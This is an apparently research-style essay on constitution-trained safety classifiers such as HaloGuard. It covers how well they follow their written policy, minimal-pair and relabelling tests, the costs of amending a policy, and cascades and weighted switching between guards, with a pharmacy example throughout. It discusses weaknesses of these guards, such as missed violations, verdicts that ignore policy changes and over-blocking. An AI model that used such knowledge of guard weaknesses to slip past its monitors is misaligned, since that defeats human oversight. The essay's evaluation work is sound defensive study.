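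Astroware AI calls its corrected figures conservative because it still counted unreviewed failures as failures. That choice can only lower the figures, but wrongly scored cases among the unreviewed successes could inflate them by more.

The corrected false-positive rate is also hard to reproduce. Astroware AI reports a drop from 4.3% to 3.2% and attributes it mainly to the relabelled prompts, which add safe prompts to the denominator. The published percentages imply about 930 misses and 490 false alarms among the reviewed failures. Pooling those counts gives a corrected rate of about 4%, so most of the reported drop must come from something else, perhaps the way Astroware AI averages over benchmarks.

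A fairer review would randomly sample all the prompts, including those where HaloGuard and the benchmark agreed. Reviewers would apply the constitution without seeing either label.

### What the constitution can explain

Sharma and colleagues claim that a constitution makes a classifier's intended behaviour open to inspection. Taken literally, this is correct, because the constitution states what the developer intended. *HaloGuard 1.0* makes a stronger claim, that its constitution is an auditable basis for the model's behaviour. This would be true only if the model had learned what the constitution says.

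Reading a constitution isn't enough to predict all of its classifier's verdicts. Anthropic's chemical-weapons constitution would lead a reader to expect the classifiers to allow graduate exam questions, but they block about a quarter of those in GPQA. HaloGuard's constitution applies equally to every language, yet its classifier blocks most safe prompts in Hindi. Verdicts can also depend on what the starting model had already learned about harm, which the constitution doesn't mention.

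The written policy is still useful when someone complains, because the pharmacy can check the classifier's decision against it. If the classifier blocked a question about storing tablets, which the policy allows, it made an error, and the pharmacy should fix the data or the training. If it blocked a request for a child's dose, which the policy prohibits, it applied the policy correctly, and the customer disagrees with the policy itself. These complaints would be hard to tell apart if the classifier had been trained on thousands of unexplained human judgements.

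HaloGuard also returns the category that a blocked prompt supposedly violates. This helps with routing but doesn't explain the verdict. The model learned to produce "unsafe" and the category name together, so it could name the correct category even if it based the verdict on a single word.

### Do guards follow the policy they are given?

Several projects from 2025 and 2026 test whether guard models follow a stated policy or a fixed notion of harm. Most test classifiers that read the policy as input, because researchers can change the policy without retraining the classifier.

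The most direct test is in *LPG* (Li, Zhao and Xiao, 2026), which took texts that broke a rule in the supplied policy and removed only that rule from the policy, so that the correct verdict changed from unsafe to safe. DynaGuard-8B, a guard trained to apply user-written policies, gave the new correct verdict in 36% of cases. In the rest, it still flagged texts that the policy no longer prohibited. Qwen3-4B, a general model half the size, was correct in 64% of cases, and in 82% when it reasoned in writing first.

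A model that rarely flags anything has an advantage in this test. With the full policy, Qwen3-4B had an F1 of 26.9, compared with 56.6 for DynaGuard, so part of Qwen3-4B's apparent flexibility may come from usually answering "safe". That tendency doesn't explain the result for Qwen3-4B with written reasoning, which had an F1 of 55.1. Li and colleagues conclude that the specialised training had weakened DynaGuard's ability to reason about policies. The two models also differ in other ways, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the training.

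They also changed the order of the rules, which should make no difference. DynaGuard's accuracy fell from 81.7% to an average of 74.2%.

Guards that don't read the policy are less likely to adapt to it. *Safety Through Reasoning* reports that WildGuard, whose prompt contains no policy, gets much worse on custom policies. *Learning Efficient Guardrails for Compliance* (2025) finds that Llama Guard 3 and 4 often classify an AI agent's actions as safe when the actions clearly violate the policy for its task. An agent can break a company's rule without doing anything most people would call harmful, so a general idea of safety isn't enough to catch every violation.

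Researchers see the same separation with images. In *PolicyShiftGuard* (2026), several models could recognise risky pictures but didn't consistently change their verdict on a picture when the policy changed. Larger models did better but were still inconsistent. *Towards Policy-Adaptive Image Guardrail* (2026) notes that developers usually train and test a guard under a single policy, which can't reveal this weakness. It proposes training under one policy and testing under others.

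Even strong models make many mistakes when rules interact. *SafePyramid* (Zhang, He and colleagues, 2026) pairs each of 1,000 conversations with three policies of increasing difficulty, each with about 20 rules. The simplest policies have independent rules, including distractors that share a conversation's topic but don't apply to it. The next level adds exceptions that waive a rule and conditions that make one stricter. The hardest level expresses the same structure in invented concepts, so a model can't rely on what it has already learned about harm. GPT-5.5, the best of the 15 models tested, found the exact set of violated rules in 54.0% of cases at the first level, 35.3% at the second and 12.9% at the third.

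Finding the exact set is a strict requirement. A model that judged 20 rules independently and got each one right 97% of the time would get the whole set right about 54% of the time. On the same assumption, the other two results correspond to about 95% and 90% accuracy per rule, so the error rate per rule roughly triples between the simplest policies and the invented ones.

None of these projects tests a classifier compiled from a single constitution, which is supposed to have a fixed notion of harm, the constitution's own. However, the results show that a guard can do well on ordinary safety tests without using the rules, so a compiled classifier's score on such tests is no evidence that it has learned any particular clause.

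### Testing the pharmacy's clauses

A minimal pair is two messages that differ only in a detail relevant to one clause. The pharmacy's extended rule has three clauses to test, which cover leaflet information, doses for animals and doses already set. The pharmacists could write 50 pairs for each clause.

| Clause | One message | The other message | Correct verdicts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leaflet information | mums 81, how much metformin should she have | mums 81, what does the metformin leaflet give as the daily maximum | Block, allow |
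| Animals | gran is 50 kilos, how many of her new tablets tonight | rex is 12 kilos, how many of his new tablets tonight | Block, block |
| Dose already set | nobodys said how many, dad missed this mornings tablet, does he take two tonight | doctor said one twice a day, dad missed this mornings tablet, does he take two tonight | Block, allow |

A pair counts as correct only if both verdicts are correct, so a classifier that blocks everything doesn't get half marks on the leaflet pairs. That classifier would still pass all the animal pairs in the table, so that group also needs pairs in which both messages are permitted, such as one asking whether Gran's tablets go in the fridge and another asking the same about Rex's tablets.

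Suppose the classifier judges both messages correctly in 46 of the 50 leaflet pairs, 40 of the 50 animal pairs and 5 of the 50 pairs about a dose already set, and judges one message correctly in every other pair. It has then judged 241 of the 300 messages correctly, or 80%, even though it has learned almost nothing about the last clause. If it blocked both messages in each of the 45 failed dose pairs, it is ignoring the fact that a doctor has set the dose, and the pharmacy needs more permitted examples with that detail.

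The last clause also requires the leaflet to give every patient the same answer, which no classifier can check from the message alone. The same question about missed tablets can require different verdicts for different medicines. A compiled classifier can only memorise which leaflets qualify, so the pharmacy should test it on medicines that don't appear in the training data. If it does badly on those, more examples won't help much, and the pharmacy would do better to look up the leaflet in a separate step.

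People should write the pairs, or at least a different model from the generator. Otherwise the test can share the generator's gaps.

### Leaving a clause out

A classifier can pass a pair without having learned the clause from the pharmacy's data, because the starting model may already have tended to reject the message. To check, the pharmacy can train a second classifier without any examples about animals and test both on the same messages. If the second also blocks Rex's dose, it has either generalised from doses for people or relied on what the starting model had already learned.

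Reversing a clause shows more clearly which verdicts the classifier learned from the policy and which reflect prior belief. The pharmacy generates data under a rule that permits doses for animals, trains another classifier on it and tests both classifiers on 100 requests for a pet's dose. Suppose the classifier trained under the original rule blocks 92 requests, and the one trained under the reversed rule still blocks 70 of those 92. Changing the clause altered only 22 verdicts, and the other 70 requests would have been blocked under either rule.

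This test is the equivalent, for a compiled classifier, of the one in which Li and colleagues removed a rule. Training twice on the same data gives slightly different classifiers, so the pharmacy should also count how many verdicts change between two training runs under the same rule. *Are LLM Safety Judges Policy-Invariant?* (2026) makes the same kind of correction for judges that read the policy. It measures the share of verdicts that change when a policy is reworded but keeps its meaning, then subtracts the share that change when the same judge runs again on the same wording.

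### Relabelling real traffic

Minimal pairs show which clauses the classifier has learned but not how often those clauses matter. To find that out, experts have to apply the written policy to real messages without seeing the classifier's verdicts. Comparing their verdicts with the classifier's measures fidelity directly and, because the messages are real, avoids the traffic gap.

Forbidden messages are rare, so a random sample of 500 of the pharmacy's 10,000 weekly messages would contain only about ten. It is more efficient to sample blocked and allowed messages separately and weight the results, much as Berlin and Swanda did with WildChat. The pharmacists could read all 258 blocked messages, find that 160 were blocked correctly, and then read 800 of the 9,742 allowed ones.

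If they find three forbidden messages among those 800, they would estimate about 37 misses for the whole week. With so few found, the true number could plausibly be anywhere from 8 to 107, a false-negative rate between 5% and 40%. The count of false alarms is exact by comparison. They could narrow the range for misses by reading more messages that score just below the threshold, where most misses are likely to be.

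The test is limited by how often the experts agree with each other. If two pharmacists agree on only 90% of the borderline messages, a classifier that agrees with one of them on 90% may be as faithful to the policy as a person can be. The pharmacy should have two people label part of the sample independently and publish their agreement rate next to the classifier's. It should also ask them to name the clause behind each verdict, because Berlin and Swanda found that annotators drifted from the written rules towards their own intuition.

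A policy-reading model could label many more messages than the pharmacists can. Its labels would first have to match theirs on a sample that includes many exceptions, since the *SafePyramid* results suggest that it will make more mistakes on exceptions.

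## What a change of policy costs, and when to read the policy at run time instead

Suppose customers complain that the pharmacy's assistant won't confirm a dose they have just copied from their own prescription. The manager adds a sentence to the rule:

> A dose may be repeated when the user quotes their own prescription.

When a sentence in the policy changes, a classifier that reads the policy at run time applies the new wording to the next message, while a compiled classifier keeps enforcing the old rule until someone has corrected its training data and then retrained, tested and deployed it.

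During the delay, the classifier keeps blocking messages that the new rule allows. In the pharmacy's week of 10,000 messages, suppose that 30 of the 200 forbidden under the old rule came from customers who quoted their own prescription and only wanted the dose confirmed, and that the classifier blocked 24 of them. Under the new rule, those 24 blocks are errors. The classifier's false-positive rate rises from 1% to 1.24% and its precision falls from 62% to 53%, although the classifier itself hasn't changed. Each further week of delay leaves about 24 more customers without an answer.

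### From a new sentence to new labels

The manager means that the assistant may say the dose back to the customer. But "repeating a dose" can also mean taking it again. A generator that took the sentence this way would write messages from customers who want a second tablet, and label them "allow". The pharmacy can catch this by having the generator write 20 examples and reading them before it does anything else. It would probably also find a carer who quotes his father's prescription, and would have to decide about him. A clearer version is:

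> If customers quote the dose on their own prescription, the assistant may repeat it to them. It may not change the dose, work out a new one or advise taking an extra one.

A customer gains little by inventing a prescription, because the assistant only repeats the number the customer supplied. But if a customer misread the label, the assistant would confirm the wrong number.

Next, the pharmacy has to find the existing examples whose labels change. Suppose 120 of its 2,000 "block" examples mention a dose a doctor prescribed.

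| What the customer does | Examples | New label |
|---|---|---|
| Quotes their own prescription and asks to confirm the dose | 70 | Allow |
| Quotes their own prescription and asks for more, less or an extra dose | 30 | Block |
| Quotes a relative's prescription | 20 | Block |

A search for the word "prescription" would miss "doctor put me on 2 a day so thats 2 for today yeah". A more reliable method is to give a model the policy and have it judge every example twice, under the old rule and under the new one. The pharmacists then read only the examples where the verdicts differ. Judging 4,000 short messages this way takes 8,000 model calls.

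A larger developer can narrow the search first. In *HaloGuard 1.0*, each record is labelled with its policy, subcategory, language and pair identifier, so a developer could check only the subcategories an amendment affects. The search should start from the source pool, because the exported corpus no longer has the tags that mark roleplay framings and formatting changes.

Every version of a message needs the new label. If the pharmacy relabels an English message but misses its Hindi translation, the classifier may learn that the exception applies only in English. Paired counterfactuals also need repair. Suppose the forbidden message "my prescription says 500mg twice a day, so thats 500 tonight?" was paired with a permitted one about the leaflet. After the amendment both are permitted, so the pair no longer shows the boundary between permitted and forbidden messages. The generator has to write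 a new forbidden message for the pair, such as "my prescription says 500mg twice a day, can I take 1000 tonight?"

### What stale examples do

The pharmacy might skip the search and only add new examples labelled "allow". The 70 old ones would then stay in the data with the label "block", and the classifier would train on contradictory labels for the same question.

With *s* stale examples and *n* new ones, the share labelled "block", and so the score that the classifier learns for these messages, is *s*/(*s* + *n*). The system allows these messages only if the score is below the threshold *t*, which requires

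*n* > *s*(1 − *t*)/*t*

With 70 stale examples, the pharmacy needs more than 70 new ones at a threshold of 0.5, more than 280 at 0.2 and more than 630 at 0.1. If it relabels the old examples instead, the contradiction disappears at any threshold. It would still need some new examples, because the 50 similar messages that are still forbidden also affect the score.

Stale labels distort the test as well. If the pharmacy had set aside a tenth of its data, about seven of the 70 examples would be among the 200 test messages labelled forbidden. A new classifier that correctly allowed all seven would seem to miss an extra 3.5% of forbidden messages. A developer who trusted that figure might lower the threshold and block messages that the amendment allows.

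### Patching or regenerating the data

To patch its dataset, the pharmacy relabels the 70 examples, adds a few hundred new ones and leaves the rest unchanged. Most verdicts on other subjects should then stay the same.

The new examples may differ from the old ones in ways unrelated to prescriptions, especially if a newer model writes them. If nearly all of them are permitted, the classifier can learn to allow messages that resemble that model's style. The pharmacy should therefore generate permitted and forbidden messages together, from the same model and in similar numbers.

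Astroware AI's developers have already patched their corpus by writing some records by hand to fix particular failures, such as false alarms on fiction, and by collecting 7,685 counterexamples to earlier false positives. They translated the handwritten records by the same process as the generated data, so that a fix made in English also applies in other languages.

Regenerating the whole dataset removes every example based on the old rule. But it also replaces examples on subjects the amendment didn't change, so verdicts on delivery times or pets may change. Errors that the pharmacy fixed by hand may come back.

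A developer can also rebuild only the affected parts, much as programmers recompile only the files that have changed. HaloGuard's pipeline allows this because it can generate new combinations of framing and format for selected subcategories. But it is hard to know which subcategories an amendment affects. The prescription rule plainly concerns doses for the customer, but it also borders on requests to raise or stop a dose and on the existing clause about missed tablets. A developer could start with HaloGuard's lists of the permitted texts most easily confused with each forbidden one.

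Even a developer who prefers patches has a reason to regenerate all the training data occasionally. If a classifier trained on the fresh data behaves differently from the patched one, some of the rules are in the patches but not in the constitution.

### Retraining, thresholds and regression tests

The pharmacy could continue training its existing classifier on the new examples alone. That would be quick, but the classifier might keep some of what it learned from the stale labels and get worse at older clauses. Retraining the base model on the corrected dataset avoids both problems, and the computing time costs too little to be a good reason not to.

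The retrained classifier produces different scores, so the pharmacy has to choose its thresholds again within the same limits on wrongly blocked messages.

Some policy changes need only a new threshold. In *HaloGuard 1.0*, the server loads the threshold for each label at run time, so an operator can make one category stricter without retraining. This works when the change covers a whole category. If the classifier gives the same score to customers who confirm a prescribed dose and customers who want to double it, no threshold can separate them.

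Regression tests check whether the amendment has broken anything that used to work. The pharmacy reruns the minimal pairs for its older clauses and adds 50 for the new one. It then runs the old and new classifiers on the same week of messages and reads only those where the two classifiers disagree.

Suppose the old and new classifiers disagree on 90 cases. In 22, the new classifier allows a customer to confirm a prescribed dose, as intended. The pharmacists have to explain the other 68. Some will be random differences between training runs, but if 20 are leaflet questions that only the new classifier blocks, the amendment has made the classifier worse at applying an older rule.

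Astroware AI makes a similar comparison across languages, measuring error rates and F1 on its English tests and a multilingual benchmark at every major training iteration. If a classifier misses less harm in English but raises more false alarms in other languages, the team adjusts the mix of training data.

Before switching, the pharmacy can run the new classifier on live messages for a few days without acting on its results. It should also keep the old classifier so it can switch back if something goes wrong. Switching back is fairly safe after a relaxation like this one, because the old classifier is stricter. After a new prohibition, it would let the newly forbidden messages through again.

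### How fast is "rapid adaptation"?

Sharma and colleagues present constitutions as a way to adapt rapidly to new threats, and write that they could adapt their classifiers "quickly (without manual data collection)" when they noticed weaknesses during development. Avoiding manual collection is the strongest part of the claim, because a developer who depends on human examples has to recruit and instruct annotators before training can start. With a constitution, data generation can begin as soon as someone has edited the text.

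Two results are the main evidence that the method can follow a change in the constitution's text. The researchers trained classifiers from a second constitution, which covered only chemical weapons, and they reduced false positives after expanding the harmless half.

Neither shows how fast it can do so, because Sharma and colleagues publish no working hours, computing costs or number of attempts. The second constitution also covered part of the subject of the first, so the team already had relevant expertise and attacks. The expanded harmless constitution came with new thresholds, more transformations and a smaller base model, so it is impossible to tell how much the edited text contributed. Anthropic's later rewrite of the biology constitution for Claude Fable 5 is better evidence that the method works on a product in use.

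*HaloGuard 1.0*, from Astroware AI, describes a weekly schedule for retraining a guard, though in response to new attacks rather than changes of policy. People attack a guarded AI agent for four days, and the developers use the other three to select successful attacks and retrain the guard.

Training the larger model takes 31 hours, which leaves 41 of those 72 hours for selecting data and testing. If the new model failed its tests, a second training run would leave only 10 hours for that work. Retraining against attacks is also easier than amending a policy, because the old labels stay correct. Astroware AI lists measuring weekly improvement as future work, so the schedule is not yet evidence that the guard improves each week.

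### The bill for one recompilation

Astroware AI trained its 0.8-billion-parameter model in 8 hours and its 4-billion-parameter model in 31, each on two NVIDIA H100 GPUs. If an H100 rents for $3 an hour, the two runs cost $48 for 16 GPU-hours and $186 for 62.

*HaloGuard 1.0* doesn't report how much work it took to generate, check or review the data, but we can estimate part of it. The corpus has 779,141 translated records with a median translation of 51 tokens, so translation produced roughly 40 million tokens of output. This excludes the instructions given to the translation models and the checks done by other models.

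If each of the 1.26 million records took three calls, and each call read 1,000 tokens and wrote 100, the records would cost about $4,500 at Claude 3.5 Haiku's prices, or 94 times as much as training the smaller model. The true figure could be much lower, because a program made some of the variants at no cost, or much higher, because refused and rejected texts used calls without adding records.

Staff time is likely to cost more than either. The table shows how a recompilation at HaloGuard's scale could reach $50,000. Only the number of records and the hours per training run come from Astroware AI, and all the rates and working hours are assumptions.

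| Work | Assumption | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Drafting and checking the policy | 40 hours at $150 | $6,000 |
| Generating and checking texts with models | Three calls per record | $4,500 |
| Reading examples | 5,000 texts, two minutes each, at $60 an hour | $10,000 |
| Training | Five runs of the larger model | $930 |
| Regression tests and attacks by specialists | 150 hours at $150 | $22,500 |
| Deployment and monitoring | 40 hours at $150 | $6,000 |
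| Total | | $49,930 |

Training makes up about 2% of this bill, so published GPU times are a poor guide to the cost of changing a policy. Patching the classifier for an amendment that affected 12 average subcategories would save only $4,480, or 9% of the total, because the models would have to write and check only about 5,000 records, at a cost of around $20. To save much more, the developer would have to read fewer examples and run fewer tests, which is safe only if the patch doesn't affect the other rules.

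### The break-even volume

A compiled classifier pays for itself when its savings on individual exchanges cover the cost of recompiling it. If a recompilation costs *C* and the classifier saves *s* per exchange compared with a policy reader, the break-even volume is

*N* = *C*/*s*

On Claude.ai traffic, the two trained Haiku classifiers cost about $0.016 per exchange and two prompted Sonnet classifiers cost about $0.060, so the trained ones save $0.044 per exchange. If each recompilation costs $50,000, the break-even volume is 50,000/0.044, or about 1.14 million exchanges between policy changes. A service with a million exchanges a day reaches that volume in just over a day, while one with 10,000 a day takes almost four months.

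How often policies change therefore matters as much as traffic. Berlin and Swanda date the first version of Cisco's harassment document to February 2025 and describe version 1.5 in their 2026 paper. If Cisco numbered its releases consecutively, it revised the document five times in about 15 months, or once every three months. If a classifier covered 29 policies and each changed at that rate, there would be about ten amendments a month. A developer could recompile once a month to include them all, but some customers would then wait weeks for a correction.

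The pharmacy is too small to benefit from trained classifiers. Suppose its amendment takes 40 hours of staff time at $75 an hour, or $3,000. With messages of 300 tokens and answers of 200, two prompted Sonnet classifiers cost about $0.0015 per exchange and two trained Haiku classifiers about $0.0004. The difference of $0.0011 saves $11 a week, so the pharmacy would need more than five years without another policy change to recover the $3,000. Including the cost of rereading a 1,000-token policy for the prompted classifiers, at a tenth of the normal price, would shorten this to a little over three years.

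Accuracy can matter more than running costs. If each wrongly blocked message costs the pharmacy $1 in extra work, lowering the false-positive rate by one percentage point saves $98 a week, almost nine times the saving on computing. The pharmacy should first compare the two kinds of classifier on its own messages. If the trained one is clearly more accurate, recompiling may be worthwhile even at this volume.

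### Smaller policy readers

If a small model can read the policy well enough, most of the $0.044 saving disappears. The table compares three possible pairs of policy readers with the trained Haiku pair, assuming a 10,000-token policy and a stored prompt reused at a tenth of the normal price.

| Policy readers | Extra cost per exchange | Break-even at $50,000 | Break-even at $5,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
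| Sonnet, verdict only, stored prompt counted as free | $0.044 | 1.14 million | 114,000 |
| Haiku, with written reasoning | $0.0035 | 14 million | 1.4 million |
| Haiku, verdict only | $0.0016 | 31 million | 3.1 million |

With a small policy reader, a developer needs 12 to 27 times as much traffic between policy changes before recompiling pays off.

The calculation assumes that one call covers the whole policy, but Berlin and Swanda's method makes a separate call for each category of harm. With 29 categories, a Haiku-priced model would read each Claude.ai exchange 29 times. This would cost about $0.46 per exchange, almost seven times the cost of the assistant itself, and the break-even volume would fall to about 112,000 exchanges.

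Putting all the policies into one prompt would avoid this, but when OpenAI tested that approach, gpt-oss-safeguard-120b produced a fully correct set of labels less than half the time. A compiled classifier such as HaloGuard covers all 29 categories in a single pass.

Whether a small model reads a policy well enough depends on the model. The table compares gpt-oss-safeguard-20b, reading Cisco's full documents, with GPT-5.4 Nano, a small general model, by the number of WildChat conversations per 1,000 on which each disagreed with Claude Opus 4.6.

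| Label | gpt-oss-safeguard-20b | GPT-5.4 Nano |
|---|---|---|
| Harassment, intent | 2.8 | 5.9 |
| Harassment, content | 1.9 | 6.8 |
| Non-violent crime, intent | 1.8 | 5.1 |
| Non-violent crime, content | 2.9 | 5.1 |
| Hate speech, intent | 0.9 | 2.2 |
| Hate speech, content | 2.4 | 4.6 |

The safeguard model came closer to Opus on every label, although the margins of error overlap for most labels. OpenAI trained it to apply policies that a developer supplies, which seems to have helped. But DynaGuard, another specialised guard, mostly kept enforcing rules that Li and colleagues had removed.

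These figures measure agreement with one larger model, not accuracy. There are about nine cases of harassment in every 1,000 conversations, so 2.8 disagreements is nearly a third of that number.

The safeguard model also sometimes failed to answer in the required format. This affected up to 4.8% of its answers on some combinations of category and definition, and Berlin and Swanda left those conversations out of the comparison. A live system can't leave them out, so at that rate the pharmacy would have 480 messages a week without a verdict and would have to ask the model again, block them or let them through.

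It is also unclear how a model that reads the policy at run time compares with a trained classifier. The published comparisons differ in policies, models or prompts, and nobody has tested a model that reads a full constitution against a classifier compiled from the same text. Sharma and colleagues' prompted baselines only partly fill this gap.

Speed is a separate obstacle. Berlin and Swanda report no response times, but a model that writes 240 tokens of reasoning at 100 tokens a second takes 2.4 seconds to reach a verdict. That delay may be acceptable before an answer starts, but it doesn't suit an output classifier that scores the answer after every token, since an average Claude.ai answer would need 607 verdicts. A policy reader could check every 100 tokens instead, but a forbidden sentence might already be on the screen by then. The system could also hold back the answer until the check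 is complete, but then customers would no longer see it appear word by word.

### Sending doubtful cases to a policy reader

A developer can combine a compiled classifier with one that reads the policy at run time. *HaloGuard 1.0* proposes running the smaller model on every message and having the larger one review uncertain cases. Both models are compiled, so a policy change means retraining both. If the reviewing model reads the policy at run time instead, new wording immediately applies to the messages it reviews.

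This saves most of the cost of reading the policy. If the trained Haiku pair checks every Claude.ai exchange and passes 5% to the Sonnet pair, the average cost is $0.019 (0.016 + 0.05 × 0.060), compared with $0.060 for reading the policy every time. Anthropic's newer cascade saves far more, but its second stage is also a trained classifier.

After an amendment, the pharmacy should send every message the old classifier blocks to the policy reader, whatever its score. The classifier may still give a score of 0.97 to a message from a customer confirming a prescribed dose, because it was trained on 70 examples that labeled such messages as violations. If the pharmacy passed on only uncertain cases, that message would never reach the reader. The classifier blocks 258 messages a week, so this would send 2.6% of the traffic to the reader.

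Sending only the classifier's uncertain and blocked cases to a policy reader works when the policy is relaxed, but fails when it adds a prohibition. Suppose the pharmacy decides to block questions about whether two medicines are safe together. The old classifier has learned to allow these questions and scores them near zero, so it neither blocks them nor marks them as uncertain. They would have to be sent to the policy reader some other way.

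### A temporary rule

Until the retrained classifier is ready, the pharmacy can put the amendment in a policy reader's prompt and send the reader selected messages. For the prescription rule, these are the blocked messages. For the rule on combining medicines, a simple program could select messages that name two medicines. If there are 600 of these a week, the reader handles 6% of the traffic. The program would miss customers who misspell a name or write "my heart pills", but it would catch many of the others on the first day.

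Adding the sentence to the compiled classifier's own template is less reliable, because the classifier may have learned to ignore the template.

A temporary rule can easily become permanent. If the pharmacy leaves the reader in place after retraining, it may not notice that the new classifier never learned the amendment. It should test the classifier with the reader switched off, then remove the rule.

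Prompting can also be a first step before training. Sharma and colleagues started with prompted classifiers, had outside organisations and individuals attack them, and then moved to trained ones. They say they switched because training let them fix weaknesses systematically and reduced the computation needed. A developer with a new policy could do the same, training a classifier only once the policy's wording has stopped changing every week.

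### Policy readers as labellers

The policy reader's verdicts can also become training data for the next fast classifier. The pharmacy would already have several weeks of verdicts on every blocked message, and its pharmacists could check a sample. Unlike generated texts, these messages come from real customers, so they help make the training data more like the classifier's traffic.

The messages are a skewed sample, however. If the reader sees only what the old classifier blocked, its labels can't correct cases where the old classifier allowed a forbidden message. The pharmacy should add a random sample of allowed messages, weighted towards those that scored just below the threshold.

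Berlin and Swanda recommend their method for producing such labels, and their process for revising the documents suits repeated retraining. After each edit, they run the new version on the same test set to see whether it settles the disagreement without causing others. The prompts, labelling guides and test suites come from the same document, so they change together. This should keep the labels consistent with the policy people read, though the benefit for a trained classifier is untested.

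A policy reader could also relabel a whole corpus. One pass over HaloGuard's 1.26 million records would cost about $2,300, compared with the assumed $50,000, given a 10,000-token policy, Haiku's prices and about 240 tokens of reasoning per record. But if the reader misapplied an exception, it would mislabel every similar example in the same way, and the next classifier would learn the mistake.

### Switching between several guards

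NVIDIA's first Aegis project proposes keeping several guards in service and learning from feedback which one to trust. Ghosh and colleagues use an established algorithm called exponential weights. Every guard starts with a weight of 1, and for each message the system picks a guard at random, with a probability proportional to its weight. Feedback then shows what the verdict should have been, and each guard's weight changes by the formula

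new weight = old weight × exp(−*η* × loss)

The further the guard's verdict was from the right answer, the larger the loss, and *η* sets how fast the weights change. Ghosh and colleagues used *η* = 0.05, so an error with a loss of 1 reduces a guard's weight by about 5%. If the pharmacy's old classifier makes 25 more such errors than its new one, its weight falls to 29% of the new one's, and the system picks the new classifier 78% of the time.

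The algorithm comes with a mathematical guarantee about regret, the number of extra errors compared with always using the guard that turns out best. For *K* guards, *T* messages and losses between 0 and 1, the expected regret is at most

ln *K*/*η* + *ηT*/8

With three guards, 1,680 messages and *η* = 0.05, the limit is about 32 errors. If the developer tunes *η* to the number of messages, the limit grows only with the square root of *T* × ln *K*, so the average regret per message approaches zero. The guarantee does not ensure that the best guard is accurate. If all three misread the prescription rule, the algorithm settles on the one that misreads it least.

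Running every guard on every message and getting feedback each time would be expensive. Ghosh and colleagues therefore alternate between short adaptation phases, in which all the guards run and receive feedback, and much longer phases in which only the best one runs while people monitor it. A developer can add a new guard or remove a weak one during this process, so the pharmacy could introduce a recompiled classifier gradually.

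Ghosh and colleagues tested the algorithm on OpenAI's moderation dataset, with GPT-4 supplying the feedback, and its performance gradually approached that of the best guard. But the policy didn't change during the test, so the result doesn't show how well the method handles an amendment. The feedback also measured agreement with GPT-4, whereas they expect a safety team to provide it in practice.

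They also tried a variant that can switch faster when another guard becomes the best. They describe it as adding a random amount to each weight, but their printed formula adds the same constant, about 0.98, to every weight in every round. This keeps a guard with a poor record from falling too far behind to recover, but it also keeps poor guards in use. If one guard is wrong on 10% of messages and another on 20%, the printed formula would pick the better one only about two thirds of the time.

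The weights respond too slowly to a narrow amendment. Only 30 of the pharmacy's 10,000 weekly messages come from customers confirming their own prescription. If the pharmacists gave feedback on 500 random messages, one or two would concern the new rule. Even if the old classifier got those wrong and matched the new one on everything else, the system would pick the new classifier only about 52% of the time. The pharmacy would do better to keep separate weights for messages that mention a prescription, or to switch classifiers once the new one has passed its tests.
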